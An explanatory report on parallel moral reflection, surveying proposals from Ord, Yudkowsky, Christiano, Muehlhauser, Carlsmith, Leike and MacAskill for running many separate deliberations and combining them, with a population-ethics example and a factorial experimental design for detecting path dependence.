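# Parallel moral reflection: running many deliberations from different starting points and combining their results

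## Why would anyone reflect on morality many times in parallel?

Parallel moral reflection is a proposed method for working out what is valuable. Living people, groups, or simulations of people deliberate separately about the same moral questions from different starting points, which can vary in who deliberates, how the questions are framed, or the order of the arguments. Somebody then compares the conclusions and perhaps combines them. The proposal responds to the worry that someone who reflects on morality for a long time may reach conclusions that depend on who they were at the start and which argument they happened to meet first.

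In this report, a run is one complete deliberation by a person, a group or a simulation. Its starting point is everything settled in advance, namely who reflects, how the question is framed and the order of the arguments. Its endpoint is the moral view held when the run stops.

### Values after better reflection

People can be wrong about what they want. A woman campaigns for a dam because she believes it will spare the villages downstream from floods, but she would stop if she learned it would drown two villages upstream. Learning this would change her choice of means but not her aims. Aristotle's defence of slavery is a harder case, because he was intelligent and interested in ethics. Anyone who thinks he would have abandoned it in better conditions is relying on extrapolation, which means working out what a person would value after more knowledge, thought and discussion.

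Some philosophers hold idealising subjectivism, the view that a thing is valuable for a person if, and because, a suitably idealised version of that person would value it. On this view, there is no further moral fact for the idealised person to get right. Moral realists, who think that moral truths hold whatever anyone's attitudes, can also ask what an idealised person would value, as the best available way of finding those truths. Both groups have a reason to care where long reflection would lead, though they disagree about what makes a conclusion correct.

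Much depends on what "suitably" means. Nearly everyone takes it to include full information, but a fully informed person whose intuitions conflict still has to decide what to do about the conflict. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, lists choices that remain open: whether and how to resolve an incoherence, how much weight to give first intuitions against simplicity and explanatory power, which arguments count as persuasive, and how far from their original preferences people will let the process take them. All of these choices arise in the most familiar model of moral reasoning, in which a person alternately adjusts general principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. This state is called reflective equilibrium, and nothing in the model guarantees that there is only one.

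### The long reflection

Stopping in the wrong equilibrium matters more for a civilisation about to do something it cannot undo. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposed that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and similar catastrophes, then take its time to consider what it wants to become. He called this period the Long Reflection, in a passage that also opens the essay *For A Deep Reflection*. The usual example of a commitment worth delaying is the settlement of space, since the first people to arrange distant galaxies according to their values may leave nobody able to rearrange them. *Long reflection*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the length as "centuries (or more)" for Ord and perhaps tens of thousands of years in another version. MacAskill has pictured ten billion people debating for ten thousand years.

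The economist Robin Hanson criticized the plan in a 2021 reply titled "'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea". Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* raises a problem more relevant to parallel reflection. MacAskill has allowed that people might augment their intellects before the reflection begins. But whether to alter humans in that way is one of the main questions the reflection should settle, and people who alter themselves first may already have put the best future out of reach. Simulated deliberation partly solves this problem, because people can try out an altered mind in a simulation without altering themselves.

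Even a flawless long reflection would be a single run, so after ten thousand years humanity would have one conclusion and no others to compare it with.

### Path dependence

Reflection is path dependent when its endpoint varies with the order or manner of reflection, even though the information met by the end is the same. For example, two people would show path dependence if they read all the same books in opposite order and disagreed as a result. A disagreement that arises because one of them has never heard of the germ theory of disease doesn't count, since they have different information.

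Forethought's essay compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot will still be near each other, whichever way they go. Over a hundred miles, a five-degree difference in heading puts them almost nine miles apart. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that people have so far done very little moral reflection, so their present agreement about health, wealth and autonomy is poor evidence that they will agree later. They treat reflection as at least partly a random walk, and they expect that different people could reach very different moral views without anyone making an empirical or conceptual mistake.

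Deliberations that diverge early may later converge, whatever order they took the arguments in, if good arguments lead toward a moral truth or if human beings have enough of their nature in common. Moorhouse and MacAskill think people are more likely to reach shared moral beliefs if moral realism is true, though they doubt that people would then act on those beliefs. If reflection always converged, one run from any starting point would be enough, so the case for many runs depends on our not knowing whether it does.

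### Drift

Drift is a change of values during reflection that the person reflecting would not have endorsed beforehand and that no good argument explains. Suppose a thinker enters a simulated seminar lasting a thousand years because she wants to know what people owe to animals and to strangers. Within four hundred years, isolation and habit, rather than any argument, have led her to care mainly about her standing in the seminar. If someone had described this change to her before she entered, she would have called it a corruption.

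A change counts as drift only if it meets both conditions of the definition. A conclusion that would have dismayed the earlier self is not drift if a good argument led to it, since people reflect partly in the hope of being surprised. A man who wishes he were more patient and becomes so through years of practice has not drifted either, even though no argument was involved.

Applying the definition is harder, because someone who has drifted may describe the change as insight. One partial test asks whether the same process would have produced the opposite conclusion just as easily, as flattery or exhaustion might. But people who love their home town would have come to love another town in the same way had they grown up there, and few would call that corruption. The test also misses ideas that take hold because of their particular content. Forethought's essay raises the possibility of ideas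 that people are very likely to adopt once they consider them, and that make them less likely to change their minds afterward. Such an idea would be an attractor, meaning a view that runs reach from many different starting points and seldom leave. A true moral theory might be an attractor too, so many runs reaching the same view does not by itself show that something has gone wrong.

Path dependence and drift can each occur without the other. Path dependence is a property of a collection of runs that end in different places, which can happen even if each one reasoned without error. Drift is a property of a single run, measured against its own beginning. If the participants in a hundred seminars all became vain in the same way, the seminars would show no path dependence. Comparing their endpoints would not reveal this shared drift, which has a cause common to all or most of the runs.

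### Three claims that cannot all be true

Population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes containing different numbers of people, gives an example of path dependence that involves no error. The problem comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Incommensurability in Population Ethics* (Nebel 2015) gives a numerical version in which level 100 is an excellent life and levels 1 and 2 are lives barely worth living. World A contains ten billion people at level 100. World A+ contains the same people, just as well off, plus enough extra people at level 1 to bring the average below 2. This takes more than 980 billion extra people, and adding 990 billion makes the total population one trillion. World Z has as many people as A+, all at level 2.

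| World | People | Welfare levels | Total (A = 100) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion | all at 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A+ | 1 trillion | 10 billion at 100, the rest at 1 | 199 | 1.99 |
| Z | 1 trillion | all at 2 | 200 | 2 |

Three claims about these worlds each look hard to deny:

- (a) Addition: A+ is at least as good as A. It contains extra people whose lives are worth living, and nobody is worse off.
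- (b) Levelling: Z is better than A+. The number of people is the same, welfare is equal, and both the total and the average are higher.
- (c) Quality: Z is not better than A. A vast population with lives barely worth living does not beat a small flourishing one. Parfit called the opposite verdict the Repugnant Conclusion.

The three claims are inconsistent, though any two of them are compatible. If Z is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A, then Z is better than A, which makes the quality claim false.

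Suppose a reasoner hears the claims one at a time, keeps those he has already accepted, and rejects a new claim only if it contradicts them. He will always accept the first two and reject the last, so the six possible orders lead to three endpoints.

| Claim heard last | Orders | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | a-b-c, b-a-c | Z is better than A |
| Addition | b-c-a, c-b-a | Adding people with good lives can make the world worse |
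| Levelling | a-c-b, c-a-b | An equal world with more welfare can be worse than an unequal one |

Philosophers have worked out and taken seriously each of these endpoints. Michael Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* rejects the quality claim, arguing that several lines of argument support the Repugnant Conclusion while only a bare and suspect intuition opposes it. Average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by average welfare, rejects addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* notes that this view implies that, for any population with very good lives, a single person at a slightly higher level would be better. Parfit himself later explored a view on which no quantity of lesser goods makes up for the loss of the best things in life. On that view the step from A+ to Z is a loss, so the view rejects levelling. It also has a counterintuitive implication. As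 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if some number of excellent days outweighs any number of drab ones, then somewhere on the scale between them are two kinds of day that differ only marginally, yet some number of the better kind outweighs any number of the worse.

The reasoner's rule is crude. A more careful reasoner would go back and drop whichever claim seemed weakest, and if the same claim seemed weakest in every order, the order would stop mattering. But when the three claims seem about equally plausible, something else has to break the tie, and that can easily be the order in which the reasoner heard them.

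Parfit suggested a way out of the contradiction, which is that A+ might be *not worse* than A without being at least as good. Nebel compares Einstein and Bach. Neither was the greater genius, but they were not exactly equal, since a slightly improved Bach would still not have been a greater genius than Einstein. One theory makes this precise with a range of critical levels. It subtracts a critical level from each person's welfare before adding up, and counts one world as better only if its total is at least as high at every level in the range and higher at some. With a range from 0 to 5, the totals for A, A+ and Z are 100, 199 and 200 at level 0, and 95, −301 and −300 at level 5. A+ has a higher total than A at level 0 but a lower one at level 5, so it is neither better nor worse. Z is better than A+ because its total is higher at every level, but it is not better than A, because its total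 is lower at level 5. All three claims therefore hold, with addition in its weaker form. But Z is now not worse than A either, and Nebel agrees with the philosopher John Broome that the range is ad hoc. The contradiction therefore needs addition in its strong form. It also needs "at least as good as" to be transitive, so that if Z is at least as good as A+, and A+ is at least as good as A, then Z is at least as good as A.

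### What one run cannot reveal

The reasoner who heard the quality claim last can argue that addition and levelling are both true and together imply that Z is better than A, so the quality claim is false. His twin, who heard addition last, can argue that levelling and quality are both true and together imply that A+ is not at least as good as A, so addition is false. Both arguments are valid, and both men have heard every claim. Each has a consistent set of beliefs and, as far as he can tell, has reached reflective equilibrium. Neither will find a faulty step by rechecking his reasoning, because there isn't one. The influence of order becomes visible only when someone compares the two endpoints.

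He could try to check this alone by asking what he would have concluded had the claims come in another order, but he would already have his own conclusion in mind. A proper check needs someone with his original opinions but without his memories. With living people, we can only approximate this by giving similar people the claims in different orders. A simulation could start the same mind afresh each time. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to make this so easy that each person could run billions of reflections from different starting points, each simulating millions of years of thought.

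Running the reasoner many times has two uses. The first is to detect whether its conclusions depend on the path it took. If the order of the three claims is random and nothing steers all the runs the same way, two runs will disagree two times in three, and five runs will all agree only once in 81. The second is to supply results to combine when the runs disagree but a decision is still needed. Combining them takes some care. Each of the three claims survives in four of the six possible orders, so a majority vote on each claim separately would accept addition, levelling and quality together, bringing back the contradiction that every single run had avoided.

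## Who has proposed parallel reflection, and how would each version work?

Most of these proposals began as definitions of what is good for a person, or what an AI should aim at, based on one ideal reflection. The proposer or a critic then noticed that this reflection could easily have led to a different conclusion.

Several of the schemes involve many copies. Copies who argue with one another make up a single run, because a mistake that convinces one can spread to the rest. They become parallel runs only if somebody keeps them apart until they finish.

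### Advisers who have lived every life

Ideal-adviser theories apply idealising subjectivism to a person's own good, with a fully informed version of that person as the adviser. In a well-known related view, the philosopher Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. J. David Velleman objected, in "Brandt's Definition of 'Good'" (1988), that the same facts can be presented in many forms and that the form affects what people want. A smoker can learn of the same risk from statistics, a photograph of a lung or an afternoon with a dying uncle, and each may affect him differently. The idea of full information doesn't specify which form to use, so it doesn't determine what he would want once he was fully informed.

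David Sobel raised a different difficulty in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994). A person can learn some things about a life only by living it, so an adviser who has to compare someone's possible lives must sample them. If she lives them one after another and remembers them all, her memories change what the later lives are like. A nun who remembers ten years as a nightclub singer is not having the life of a nun who entered the convent at eighteen. From the second life onward, the adviser therefore samples something other than the life in question. What she samples depends on the order of the lives, and ten lives can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways.

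Sobel also considered an adviser with amnesia, who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and gets all her memories back at the end. This comes close to the fresh start that parallel runs need. But once she remembers both a life in which she cared only about prayer and one in which she cared only about applause, she needs some standard for ranking them. If she uses the nun's standard or the singer's, she has picked one of the endpoints. If she uses another, someone has to explain where it came from and why she should use it. Sobel concluded that no single fully informed point of view could define a person's good. He used the amnesia story to test a theory, not to recommend a procedure.

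Connie Rosati's "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995) focused on the adviser's character. What people can appreciate about a life depends on their temperament. A reserved man may have to become gregarious to appreciate a gregarious life, and it is then unclear why the reserved man should take advice from the person he became. Giving the adviser more information makes this worse, since each new kind of experience may change the adviser further.

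These objections are more serious for a definition of a person's good as the adviser's verdict, which requires the adviser to give one verdict, than for a test of whether reflection is path dependent. The disagreement between the nun and the singer is enough to show path dependence. But Sobel's last step is also a problem for the test, because somebody has to read the reports when the runs are over, and that reader has a temperament and a history like everyone else.

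### Yudkowsky's spread, and his survey of procedures

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, extended the idea from one person to everybody. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that a superintelligent machine should first work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had grown up further together. It should then act where this extrapolation "converges rather than diverges".

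Yudkowsky's running example is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond that is actually in box B. Very little extrapolation is needed to say that Fred wants box B. Working out what he would want in an AI's code takes an enormous amount of extrapolation, because Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and would need years of teaching before he could answer. Yudkowsky remarked that versions of Fred in different branches of history would probably write different AIs even after the same education.

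He introduced three quantities to describe how far an extrapolation can be trusted, though he called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

- Spread is the unpredictability of the extrapolated wish. If Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on quantum chance, unknown facts or calculations too long to carry out, then his wish has spread. Two separate runs of the same tomorrow would disagree 42 per cent of the time.
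- Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred is muddled if he would not want the banana once he had it and would complain bitterly if he didn't get it.
- Distance is the difficulty of explaining the extrapolated wish to the present person. At short distance Fred would agree as soon as he heard the explanation. At long distance he would find the wish incomprehensible.

Only spread is measured by comparing runs. Every run might find Fred muddled about bananas in the same way, and every run might end in a wish that the present Fred cannot understand. Spread can also grow or shrink as reflection goes deeper. Uncertainty about what kind of person to become may make someone unsure about a million later choices. But someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might, after becoming nicer, predictably move to Australia.

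Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to include people's influence on one another, since nobody grows up in isolation. The machine would therefore simulate, or at least predict, the reflection of humankind as a whole, which could vary with anything about the future that the machine cannot foresee. Where the spread is large, he wanted the machine to leave options open and wait for people to decide. If spread and muddle together became too great, a young system should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down in an orderly way, rather than guess. He weighed agreement by its strength and clarity as well as by the number of people who agreed.

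The programmers choose the procedure that extrapolates humanity's wishes, and that procedure is itself a starting point. Yudkowsky meant it only as a first version, which the extrapolated wishes could then rewrite. He thought different acceptable first versions might settle into different self-consistent final ones, or might all lead to much the same one. He suggested that the machine could survey the possible first procedures and the final procedures they lead to. It could also extrapolate what humane philosophers would think of the whole collection, in case one alternative clearly stood out as best. If several acceptable endpoints remained, each the best by its own criterion, he did not mind which one people reached, as long as it was a good place to live.

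He was so relaxed because a bird outside the programmers' window might change the next billion years as much as their deliberate choices, and no procedure could prevent that. He thought the programmers had a duty not to give themselves a bigger vote than anyone else. To check this, he imagined terrorists who sincerely feared their own mistakes writing such a system, and asked what advice he would want them to follow. He would want them not to trust their present selves and to include the whole world in the extrapolation, and he then followed the same advice himself.

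The tolerance depends on what counts as "acceptable". A final procedure's approval of itself is weak evidence in its favour, because a procedure that had made everyone vain might approve of itself too. Yudkowsky considered appointing a broad-minded person as a last judge, to look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. But he was sure that something in any good future would horrify us. He thought that even most abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage in the America of 2000. A judge who rejects whatever horrifies him will therefore reject moral progress along with corruption. Of the proposals in this literature, the survey of procedures comes closest to a systematic comparison of runs, but Yudkowsky gave it only a few sentences in a plan for building a machine.

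### One person with an enormous computer

Yudkowsky described the extrapolation itself only as "something complicated". In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* recommended philosophers' theories of idealised preference as a promising approach to machine ethics. In April of that year, the researcher Paul Christiano tried to spell the procedure out in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's name for specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as what someone would value under ideal conditions, instead of listing them. Christiano did not think he had solved the problem of controlling AI, but he claimed that, to his knowledge, nobody had previously written down a precise goal that a machine could pursue without restrictions and without obviously terrible consequences.

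The construction has three steps. First, someone records a large amount of what one person saw and how he responded, and defines the person mathematically as the simplest model that fits the record. Christiano argued that the fragility of human minds makes this easier, because a slightly wrong model will soon make predictions that don't match the record and can be ruled out. Second, someone defines what the modelled person would do in a favourable environment with a computer of practically unlimited power. There he can copy himself, simulate other people and build a civilisation that deliberates for as long as it likes. Third, he returns a utility, a number that the AI tries to make as large as possible. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post on the same family of ideas, gives a simpler summary in which the modelled brain reflects for centuries and then provides a utility function.

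The AI can reason about what this computation would produce without having to run it, much as a mathematician can prove things about a calculation too long to perform. Christiano hoped that if people can understand roughly what such a process would produce, a machine as clever as they are can too.

This scheme was a definition of value, and its basic form contains only one run. The simulated civilisation may be huge, but it grows from one mind, and its first few hours may strongly affect the outcome. An early critic pointed out that the scheme would fail if the simulated person were a village fool, and asked how anyone could know that a reasonably intelligent person was intelligent enough. Another critic thought it superficial to hand a hard problem to a large number of people who don't exist. There was also a worry that the machine might simulate people in misery if that were convenient.

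Replacing one person with twenty would partly answer the question about the fool. Since the scheme is a definition, writing twenty versions takes little more work than writing one, apart from making the recordings. The machine would then have to reason about twenty imaginary civilisations, and it might find that they disagree. Somebody would still have to decide how to combine the twenty utilities, which have no common unit.

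### Muehlhauser's extreme effort

Muehlhauser later worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know what kinds of beings deserve moral concern. In an appendix to his *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, he described how he would ideally make moral judgements, and called this the "extreme effort" version of his process. He imagines a large population of copies of himself who learn many true facts, consider many moral arguments and undergo various experiences. They argue with one another and with other people, trade, bet and vote. Then they collectively advise him on what to value and why.

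Muehlhauser never proposed to build this population. He is not a moral realist, so he treats a moral judgement as a forecast of what his own values would be after such a process. The copies specify what he is forecasting, and he hoped that a concrete scenario would keep him from making up whatever answer felt nice. He also made forecasts he could check, such as what he would think about a given case two months later.

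The copies talk to one another, so they form a single run. Muehlhauser instead varies the starting point in his imagination. When he considers a moral question, he asks how he would feel about a practice if he had been born into a world where it was already commonplace, or in another century or country, or with a greater tendency to depression. He also asks how a reasoner on another planet would feel if its species produced far more offspring than humans do. If an intuition depends on one of these accidents, he has to decide whether the accident is a legitimate source of moral views. He simply treats some intuitions as errors, such as an inborn disgust at spiders. This form of parallel reflection needs no extra resources, but its weakness is that the same person imagines all the alternatives.

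The philosopher Peter Carruthers invented a character named Phenumb, who has ordinary conscious sights, sounds and pains but feels nothing when he gets what he wants or fails to get it. Carruthers thinks it obvious that Phenumb deserves moral concern. Muehlhauser at first had the same intuition, but on reflection he leaned toward thinking that Phenumb's consciousness does not make him an object of concern if none of his experiences feels good or bad. Carruthers would attribute this change to an illusion. He thinks we cannot imagine a frustrated desire without imagining how it feels, so an unfelt frustration fails to engage our sympathy.

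Muehlhauser expected some convergence between people who went through a sensible version of the process, but he did not expect everyone who read his report within five years to end up with roughly the same values. He suggested that several people try the exercise more or less independently and publish their judgements on dozens of variations of dozens of cases, with a summary table for each person. This would be a set of parallel runs with living people, without simulation, though it would cover only a short stretch of reflection.

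### Ghosts and small steps

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether any procedure of this kind could define what is valuable for a person. If his reflection is path dependent, several fully informed versions of him may value very different things, and the facts don't determine which version counts. His present preferences about how to reflect may not determine it either, because they may conflict or depend on the weather and what he had for breakfast. Using the preferences of an idealised self sets too weak a test. If someone brainwashed him into loving paperclips, he could also end up convinced that the brainwashing had opened his eyes. Yudkowsky's survey faces the same problem, since there may be very many self-consistent endpoints.

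Carlsmith nevertheless found one such procedure helpful to think about. He first imagines a single ghost of himself that can leave his body, go anywhere in space and time, and replay history with some detail changed. The ghost has unlimited patience but is no cleverer than he is. He trusts it a good deal, partly because it is so limited. He then lets it copy itself, move to a separate realm with any technology it likes, talk to any actual or possible human being, and try out changes to its own mind. When one ghost explores something that might derange it, a crowd of others watches over it. After as much of this as they want, perhaps after building a parliament or a civilisation, the ghosts report back on what they value.

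A respondent to Carlsmith proposed a way to make the exploring safer. A supervising copy sends several explorers into a locked room to pursue a risky line of thought and write down their conclusion. The supervisor reads it only if every explorer passes a lie-detector test while denying that they encountered an idea that takes over the minds of those who think it. The test can fail if the idea leaves the explorers sincerely convinced that nothing happened to them.

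Carlsmith treats the ghost civilisations as advisers, any number of them, whom he may consult and may also refuse. Unlike Christiano in 2012, he does not want their report to define anything. When he tries to use it that way, he runs into questions about how much civilisations with nearly identical beginnings would diverge, how to fix the details without being arbitrary, and how many ghosts should check the checkers. At first he is strongly inclined to defer to the civilisations. He becomes less confident as they grow more alien, and he thinks that choosing to follow them at that stage would be more an act of creation than of discovery. In Yudkowsky's terms, his trust falls as distance grows, whatever the spread. The civilisations show him which of his possible selves exist, but the decision remains his.

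Christiano agreed that people can too easily come to approve of themselves, and suggested improving a person in small steps, with each version approving the next before it takes over. He thought the early steps might be easy to trust, such as removing the risk of extinction or some kinds of destructive conflict, so that people could think without fending off catastrophe. After a few such steps the obvious improvements run out, and it is again hard to tell which improvement is best. Even the easy steps involve choices of value, because a person has conflicting desires and each way of improving him may shift the balance between them. In a group, the early steps can also shift the balance of power.

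Small steps also don't guarantee that the first person in a chain would approve of the last. Suppose each approval has a one in a thousand chance of allowing a change that the original person would have called a corruption. After a thousand steps, the chance that no such change has been allowed is about 37 per cent. Several separate chains would probably go wrong in different places, and comparing their endpoints could reveal this.

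Late in 2021 Christiano revised his definition along similar lines. He had come to worry that a real AI might be unable to reason about the abstract computation in his 2012 version, and that people in a situation so unlike ours might reach bad conclusions. In the revised version, people living in the real world under the protection of their AI answer questions about their own future. They can pass a question on to their slightly later selves, who can pass it on again. He conceded that if the later people grow wiser and come to regret how the deliberation began, they have a reason to hide it, because admitting it would lead the AI to choose a different history in which they never exist. In any kind of run, then, a favourable verdict from the people at the end may partly express their wish to exist.

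### Simulated assemblies

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, wanted a method that engineers could build in the medium term. The subtitle of his *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (March 2023) presents it as a step toward Yudkowsky's goal. AI systems already have to take positions on questions of value, such as whether to refuse a request for a racist joke or what to say to someone who asks about abortion. Leike expected them to face harder ones, such as what research to pursue and which drugs are safe enough to approve. He borrowed from deliberative democracy, in which small groups of ordinary citizens hear evidence and discuss an issue before giving a judgement. He proposed collecting records of such deliberations, training a language model to imitate the participants, and then using the model to simulate deliberations on questions that no real group has discussed.

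In Leike's proposal, simulated citizens deliberate and produce an answer that an AI system can act on. He meant it as a practical plan, though he added that it was his own idea and not necessarily his company's view, and that he was not a social scientist. Simulation also makes it easy to repeat a deliberation. An operator can put the same question to a hundred simulated assemblies, changing who sits in them, who speaks first or how the question is worded. A real assembly takes time and money, and its members can't unlearn the opinions they form. But if one model simulates all the assemblies, they may all share its errors.

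*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) contains an objection to the whole approach. Democratic institutions serve several values, some of which have nothing to do with the quality of the decision. Taking part can be valuable in itself, and a simulation leaves that out even if it reaches the same decision as the citizens. On this view, people should not automate the parts of democracy that matter for their own sake. The objection is strong when simulated assemblies replace real ones, but much weaker when organisers use them as a test and the citizens still decide. For example, organisers might simulate an assembly two hundred times, find that the verdict flips with the order of the speakers, and warn the real citizens about it.

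### Separate societies

Living people can also reflect in parallel by working in separate groups. Ord's long reflection is a single conversation among all of humanity, but in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues for a "morally exploratory" world, in which many cultures and forms of government exist side by side for a long time. This would give better ones a chance to emerge and keep any single set of values from becoming locked in. One of his examples is the charter city, a self-governing city whose laws differ from those of the surrounding country. Libertarians have been the main promoters of charter cities, but he points out that a city could try almost any social structure and people could see how it went.

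MacAskill's cities would differ from one another far more than simulations of one mind would. Each would have its own people, laws, schools and stories, and would produce a way of life as well as a moral view. MacAskill meant the proposal as a practical policy that people could begin now. The cities are hard to use as a comparison because they don't stay separate. To protect the inhabitants, MacAskill wants people to be able to leave a city they dislike. But if everyone who dislikes a city's morality moves away, those who remain will agree with it, and their agreement will be weak evidence of where reflection led. Banning people from leaving would keep the cities separate, but it would trap people in them.

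Societies that deliberate side by side also compete, and competition may determine the outcome. A city that deliberates slowly may lose land, trade or young people to one that doesn't deliberate. Christiano's 2021 essay "Decoupling deliberation from competition" addresses this problem. He uses "deliberation" for working out what we want, learning, talking and settling disagreements, and "competition" for activities such as making money, campaigning and fighting wars. Competition rewards communities for becoming good at winning, and it favours ideologies that spread well, whether or not anybody has good reason to believe them. He hopes that AI systems which reliably serve their users could take over the competing, protecting each group and looking after its resources while the group deliberates at its own speed. This would be hard to achieve, because every group would need an AI it could trust.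 Without that, several societies could drift the same way because they were all under the same pressure to win.

In theory, the 2025 proposal by Moorhouse and MacAskill for simulated reflection avoids both problems, because nobody migrates between simulations and a slow one loses nothing to a fast one. It also returns to Sobel's idea of an amnesiac adviser, with billions of memories instead of a few. The woman who ordered the reflections receives billions of reports, each from someone who began with her opinions, and can count how many reached each conclusion. But the reports may be at what Yudkowsky called a long distance from her, in which case she could tell that two of them disagree without understanding what either one recommends.

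## How would the runs be set up so that path dependence shows?

Two people who disagree about population ethics usually also differ in upbringing, temperament, reading and friends, so we can't tell from their disagreement whether the order in which they met the arguments mattered. To find out, an experimenter needs runs that differ only in that order. The proposals for parallel reflection mostly don't explain how to set up such runs, although this is an ordinary problem of experimental design.

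### What to vary and what to keep the same

*The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, an essay on moral reflection without moral realism, describes an imagined retreat where a person can experiment on simulated copies of her younger self. She could find out what she would value if she had read Derek Parfit or Peter Singer after the blog LessWrong instead of before it, or if she had first met the effective altruism movement in San Francisco rather than Oxford. The first experiment comes close to changing only the reading order. The second changes her friends, her career and the arguments she hears all at once, so if the copies disagree, she won't know which of these mattered.

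An experimenter can vary at least five things:

- The person who reflects. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) had language models play 500 characters, drawn at random from all the combinations of six personal attributes. Drawing from all combinations keeps the attributes from going together, as age and wealth do in real life, so their effects are easier to separate.
- The framing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires that different wordings keep the task, the content and the answer format the same, so that they all measure one thing. "Which world is better?" and "Which world would you create?" fail this test, because someone can think a world better and still refuse to create it.
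- The order of the arguments. Some arguments reply to others and make little sense before them. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) shuffled debates while respecting which argument attacked or supported which, and a language model still became worse at ranking the arguments' strength. A reflector who misunderstands a shuffled argument has not shown path dependence, so the experimenter should test comprehension.
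- The discussion partners. In one experiment in *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a model discussed a moral dilemma with three others whose positions the researchers had assigned. The models wrote their arguments as they went along, so the positions stayed fixed but the wording did not.
- The time allowed. A view that looks settled after a year may not survive ten.

Everything the experimenter isn't studying should be the same in every run, including the reflector's age, memories, library and hours of sleep. Age matters because moral views may become harder to change as people get older. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Dealing with Moral Multiplicity* (2013) suggests, from informal experience, that people over about 25 rarely change their moral views, so the result of a simulation that began in childhood would depend heavily on which ideas the reflector encountered before then.

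Some influences on a reflector cannot be made neutral. The essay on moral uncertainty points out that years spent alone may make her lonely and bored, while company may make her sympathetic to her companions' values. Even an AI adviser that tries to be neutral has to choose its words. If the experimenter gives every run the same companions and the same script, these influences cannot explain why two runs differ, but they may still push all the runs the same way.

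A check that the starting points really vary would also help. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), groups of 16 language-model agents searched a grid for high payoffs and learned from their neighbours in a network. Agents began at the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 cases, and the shape of the network seemed to make no difference to how well they did. When the researchers randomised the first moves, the effect of the network appeared. Simulated philosophers with different names but the same initial opinion could hide path dependence in the same way.

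### Seventy-two runs

A factorial design separates the effects of several causes by testing every combination of them. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) used a small one. In a pilot study, models that stuck to one ethical framework while reasoning were slightly more accurate, but this was only a correlation. The researchers therefore proposed an experiment that varied whether the choice of framework was free or fixed and whether answers were structured or free-form. All four combinations used the same 100 scenarios.

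The three claims about worlds A, A+ and Z can be used in a larger design that varies the person, the framing and the order of the claims. Four people, such as a nurse, an economist, a monk and a farmer, could each see the same facts as a table of numbers, a drawing with blocks and a story about three planets. With all six orders of the claims, this makes 4 × 3 × 6 = 72 runs, or 18 for each person, 24 for each framing and 12 for each order.

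A simulated nurse can start each of her 18 runs afresh, with no memory of the others. With living people, the experimenter would need 72 participants, one for each run, and could compare nurses with economists but could not compare the same nurse across different runs.

At the end of each run, the experimenter records which claim the reflector gave up. In the three invented sets of results below, each cell gives the number of runs that dropped addition, levelling and quality, in that order.

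| Person | Order decides | Person decides | Almost all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 6, 6, 6 | 18, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 18 |
| Economist | 6, 6, 6 | 0, 0, 18 | 0, 0, 18 |
| Monk | 6, 6, 6 | 0, 18, 0 | 1, 0, 17 |
| Farmer | 6, 6, 6 | 0, 0, 18 | 0, 1, 17 |
| All 72 runs | 24, 24, 24 | 18, 18, 36 | 1, 1, 70 |

If order decides which claim reflectors drop, they all drop the last one, which means each claim is dropped in 24 runs. Reflectors choosing at random would also drop each claim in about 24 runs, but sorting the runs by order distinguishes the two cases. In the 12 runs that present the claims in the order addition, levelling, quality, all 12 reflectors would drop quality if order decides, compared with about four if they chose at random.

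If the outcome depends only on the person, the order of the arguments makes no difference. The nurse always ends up rejecting addition, so the experimenter learns something about the nurse. Reshuffling the arguments will never reveal this dependence on who reflects. In the third pattern, neither the person nor the order matters much, at least among these four people.

### Dividing the variation

Real results would be messier, with each factor explaining part of the variation. To measure the parts, score each run 1 if it dropped the quality claim and 0 if it didn't. The variance V is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Since every combination appears equally often, it divides exactly:

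$$V_{\text{total}} = V_{\text{person}} + V_{\text{framing}} + V_{\text{order}} + V_{\text{rest}}$$

V_person is the variance of the four people's average scores, and the terms for framing and order work the same way. When order decides, two of the six orders have an average of 1 and four have an average of 0, so V_order is 2/9, equal to the total variance. Every person's average is 1/3, so V_person is zero. When the person decides, the four people's averages are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so V_person is 1/4, again equal to the total variance. The score doesn't distinguish dropping addition from dropping levelling, so the experimenter should repeat the calculation for those claims.

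In the third pattern the total variance is only 0.027. If the two unusual runs differ in person, framing and order, about 90 per cent of it falls into V_rest. Readers given only the percentages would find this puzzling, because they would not see that the runs barely varied.

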